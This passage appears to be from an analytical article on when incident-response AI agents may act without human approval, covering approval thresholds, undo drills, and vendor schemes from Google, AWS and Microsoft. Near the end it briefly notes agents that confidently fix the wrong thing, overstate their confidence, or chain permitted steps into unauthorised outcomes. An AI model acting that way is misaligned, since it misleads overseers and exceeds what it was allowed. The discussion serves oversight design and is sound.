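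Reducing the harm from a failed undo can help more than running more drills. Suppose the agent first moves only 50 tenants, then spends 5 minutes checking whether their service has improved. If it has picked the wrong cell and the undo fails, one batch restore causes 300 tenant-hours of harm instead of 16,500. After 30 clean drills, $U$ is then about 32. The other 350 tenants wait 5 minutes longer, so the benefit of acting alone falls from 100 tenant-hours to 71. The threshold is $32/103$, or 0.31, compared with 0.94 for moving the whole cell at once. This works only if the check reliably reveals the mistake before the agent moves the rest.

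### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers do not catch every error. If they stop a share $s$ of wrong actions, asking avoids only $sU$ of the harm, and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{sU}{sU + cd}.$$

When $U$ is 1,606 tenant-hours, a reviewer who stops half of the wrong actions lowers the threshold from 0.94 to 0.89. If the reviewer approves everything, the threshold is zero, because asking for approval adds delay without stopping any wrong actions.

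A threshold of zero does not make the agent safe, because the comparison leaves out a third choice, in which the agent does nothing and engineers find the remedy themselves. If they need two hours, they lose 800 tenant-hours that a correct action would have saved. Acting is then better than doing nothing only if $p$ exceeds $1606/2406$, or 0.67. Below that level, a company with inattentive reviewers should keep the agent from acting until it has fixed the review.

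Reviewers also reject good remedies. Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of wrong actions but rejects 10% of right ones, and each mistaken rejection causes a two-hour delay while engineers look for another solution. The average delay to a right remedy rises from 15 minutes to 25.5. With these figures, the autonomy threshold for an action with a 5-minute undo and 300 clean drills falls from 0.67 to 0.49.

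Companies can measure some of these quantities. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. The response time gives $d$. The override rate does not give $s$, because reviewers who never override an agent may have a perfect agent or may not be reading its proposals. A company could estimate $s$ by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue while blocking them from running.

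### How Google, AWS and Microsoft decide

Google has the most detailed published scheme. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy:

- At L0, humans do everything.
- At L1, software monitors and investigates, and humans choose and carry out the remedy.
- At L2, the agent also carries out the remedy, but only after a human approves it.
- At L3, the agent acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations.
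- At L4, it plans a series of steps, watches their effects and changes course, which includes rolling back an action that makes matters worse.

Google's incident agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It can't change live systems directly, so it sends each proposal to a separate program, Actus, which carries out a dry run, checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for conflicting actions in progress. If the risk score is high or the live systems look abnormal, Actus downgrades an L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action at once.

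The risk score accounts for the time of day, releases in progress and other incidents. Draining a cell may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak. A drill record alone cannot capture this, because $U$ changes with load.

To reach L3, an agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate against remedies that human experts have verified. An agent that recommends a rollback gets credit only if it names the exact program and version. This scoring measures $p$ well but leaves $U$ unknown. Google's published criteria include no undo time or rollback success rate, so they don't measure reversibility or label actions by it.

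Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires approval for every change made by its DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and drafts repair plans. AWS's *What's new* dates the agent's ability to modify customers' resources to 25 August 2026, and the feature is off by default. When the agent reaches a step that would modify resources, it stops until an operator approves or rejects the step. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) likewise describes the permissions supplied for the feature as being for "operator-approved mutations". One approval can apparently cover more than a single operation, since the sample button labels in AWS's *ApprovalAction* include "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader".

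In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature with two staged faults. The agent repaired a missing network route after a one-click approval. It refused to restore a deleted firewall rule because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. It also refuses to delete servers, storage or databases, even with an operator's approval, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials.

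AWS therefore sorts actions by hand, and reversibility is probably only one of its reasons. A firewall rule is as easy to remove as a network route, but it may expose a database to attackers while in place, and removing it does not recover any data they copied. The agent's repair plans also include instructions for reverting changes, but these provide no measured value of $U$ until someone has carried them out and timed them.

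Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets customers choose between Review mode, in which an administrator approves or denies each infrastructure change, and Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents on live systems, but new incident response plans use Autonomous mode by default.

In Review mode, the agent needs approval to restart an application but not to send an email, because the approval buttons cover only infrastructure operations. Customers can add their own checks for other actions. The default often requires approval for the action with the lower undo cost, since a restart may cause a minute of downtime and nobody can recall a sent email.

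Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous. In another guide, Microsoft's condition for switching is that customers are "confident in the pattern". A fault that occurs twice a week would produce eight approvals in four weeks. Even if the reviewers are perfect, eight correct proposals in a row show with 95% confidence only that the agent is right more than 69% of the time. With a 5-minute undo, that is enough to meet the threshold of 0.67 that applies after 300 clean drills, but not the threshold of 0.94 that applies after 30. Neither guide makes reversibility, measured or labelled, a condition for switching modes.

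### Frameworks that name reversibility

IMDA's framework lists reversibility among the factors organisations should consider when judging how much harm an agent could do. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but a change that leads to a contract or a sale may be hard to reverse. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and includes a case study that turns this advice into a working rule.

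Dayos, a company that sells business automation, replaced its own IT support system with an agent. The company scored every type of support request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether human review was realistic.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act with no engineer involved |
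| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to account structures and data mappings | Diagnose, then act after an engineer approves |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Live deployments, security changes | Nothing |

These labels are human judgements, and the case study describes no test of an undo. "Fully reversible" is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder, an administrator can withdraw it in seconds, but that person may already have read the files. A reviewer audits a sample of tier 1 actions every two weeks. The undo cost should include the time before an audit finds a mistake, which for mistakes that only the audit can reveal would be a week on average, and longer if the first sample misses them.

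Other proposals focus on making undo available. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists rollback mechanisms among the shared systems that agents will need, and notes that these mechanisms help even if few organisations adopt them. It treats when to use a rollback as a separate question.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways to intervene: pausing an action, escalating it to a human, modifying it, deferring it, rolling it back and narrowing the agent's permissions. Tallam's prototype decides which response applies within a few microseconds. The tests cover that speed, the limits on delegated permissions and the audit trail, but they were not designed to time a rollback or check whether it restores the earlier state.

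### An agent that learned what it could reset

*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) presents a version of a measured threshold for robots trained by trial and error. The paper addresses the need for someone to put the robot back at the start after each attempt. If the robot has fallen off a ledge, for example, it can't get back by itself.

They trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together. A forward policy learned the task, and a reset policy learned to return to the starting state. While practising, the reset policy also learned a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates how well it could return after action $a$ in state $s$. The system stopped the forward policy when

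$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

and let the reset policy take over. The researchers trained several copies of the estimate, because disagreement between them reveals situations in which the robot has little experience. In simulated tasks, the method greatly reduced the number of resets that needed outside help.

The estimate of resettability came from actual attempts to reset, unlike GuardedAct's scores and Dayos's tiers. But a simulated robot can fail to return thousands of times with almost no harm, and it learns where the ledge is partly by falling off. An operations agent can't learn the limits of a database restore this way on live tenants. Drills on a separate copy are the nearest substitute, but they produce far fewer attempts.

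### A record for each type of action

A company could connect drills to permissions by keeping a record for each type of action and having the approval system read it. This is a proposal, and neither the three vendors nor the frameworks above describe such a record in use. For the example service, the record might contain these invented entries.

| Entry | Failover of one cell |
|---|---|
| Drills since the procedure last changed | 30 clean, 0 failed |
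| Earlier failures | 1, from an expired password |
| Slowest undo | 40 minutes, from the mistake to the last data check |
| Cost if the undo fails | 16,500 tenant-hours |
| Tested scope | One cell of up to 500 tenants, with up to 20 minutes of new orders |
| Effects that nobody can undo | Payment reminders, which the procedure holds back for an hour |
| Last test | 1 October 2026 |
| Expiry date | 2 December 2026, or the next change to the script, schema or router |

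The threshold for this action is 0.95, given a 40-minute undo and 30 clean drills. The agent must ask for approval again if the action falls outside the tested scope or the expiry date has passed. It also loses permission if a drill fails, until engineers have repaired the procedure and collected new evidence.

The expiry date can come from the same rule. An agent that is right 95% of the time breaks even when $U$ is $100 \times 0.95/0.05$, or 1,900 tenant-hours. With a 40-minute undo, $U$ reaches that figure when the chance of a failed undo is 9.7%. If the undo path breaks once every 20 months on average and a clean drill finds every fault, the chance reaches 9.7% after

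$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-0.097)}{0.05} \approx 2 \text{ months.}$$

The date would come after three weeks for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and after two and a half days for one that is right 80% of the time. Less accurate agents therefore need more recent evidence, as well as enough clean drills to meet the threshold.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar discipline for deciding whether an agent may keep a change it has made to its own instructions or tools. The system freezes the proposed change, tests it on new cases and accepts it only if the conservative end of the estimate is good enough. If someone alters the proposal after seeing the results, the old cases no longer count. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a working agent.

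The record for an action type should also link to what the agent did each time. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap*, an engineer's article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software body, lists what to keep for each action, namely the data the agent saw, the policies in force, the model version, the explanations it rejected, the action and the outcome. With these records, a company can calculate $p$ separately for each action type and notice when a new model version makes the old figure unreliable.

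### Objections to measured thresholds

Measurements go stale, and AI coding tools may speed this up. If a company makes four times as many changes and the undo path breaks four times as often, the two months in the record shrink to about 15 days. An expiry date limits the damage only if the company updates its assumed failure rate. CNCF's author considers outdated written procedures arguably worse than none, because people follow them confidently and do the wrong thing. An outdated record of clean drills could have the same effect.

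Teams might also favor easy cases in their drills, especially if clean drills earn their agent more freedom. Recording the tested scope helps, because the agent then can't use thirty drills on a quiet cell to justify moving a busy one. Having someone outside the team choose the cell and the time at random would help further. In Lonkar's scheme, too, whatever proposes a change has no control over the test.

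A harder problem is that the undo may depend on the failing system, as several of Google's recovery arrangements did. Suppose an undo fails 1% of the time on a healthy day but 20% of the time during an outage that has also damaged the network or the password store. With a 40-minute undo, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.97. Just before each action, the approval system could check that the standby responds, the passwords work and a recent backup is readable. These checks would fit naturally into Google's pre-flight checks. They take seconds and catch some of these faults, but only a full undo can show that the data will come back intact.

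New actions have no record, so the cautious rule sets their threshold at 0.99, and in practice the agent has to ask. This is reasonable for one new action, but an agent that writes its own commands could produce a new one every time. Microsoft's agent, for example, can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool. A record for each action type works better with a limited menu, such as AWS's list of supported actions or the registry of tools that Actus offers to agents at Google.

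An agent limited to a small set of actions can still combine them, and Tallam points out that a sequence of individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody authorised. The chance of a failed undo also grows with each step, just as the risk of a rollback grows with each intervening change. A company would have to drill undoing common sequences as a whole, or limit how many steps an agent can take before asking for approval.

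Drills also cost money and may not be worth it for rare actions. If an agent is right 95% of the time, and a failover has a 40-minute undo and 300 clean drills, letting the agent act without asking saves about 70 tenant-hours per incident on average. That adds up to 3,500 tenant-hours a year at 50 incidents but only 140 at two, which hardly justifies 300 drills if each takes an engineer an hour. For rare actions, it is cheaper to keep the approval step and make it faster. The company still needs some drills, because a human can also approve a wrong failover.

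Finally, the estimate of $p$ may be wrong. Engineers at the event described in the CNCF article told of agents that "confidently fix the wrong thing", so a count of past outcomes is a better basis for $p$ than the agent's own confidence. In the same example, if an agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, letting it act alone loses about 19 tenant-hours per incident instead of saving 70.

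Counting outcomes also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent exceeds a threshold of 0.83, a company needs 17 correct proposals in a row for that kind of incident. For the 0.95 threshold in the record above, it needs 58. A company that sees such an incident once a month would wait almost five years for them, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then.
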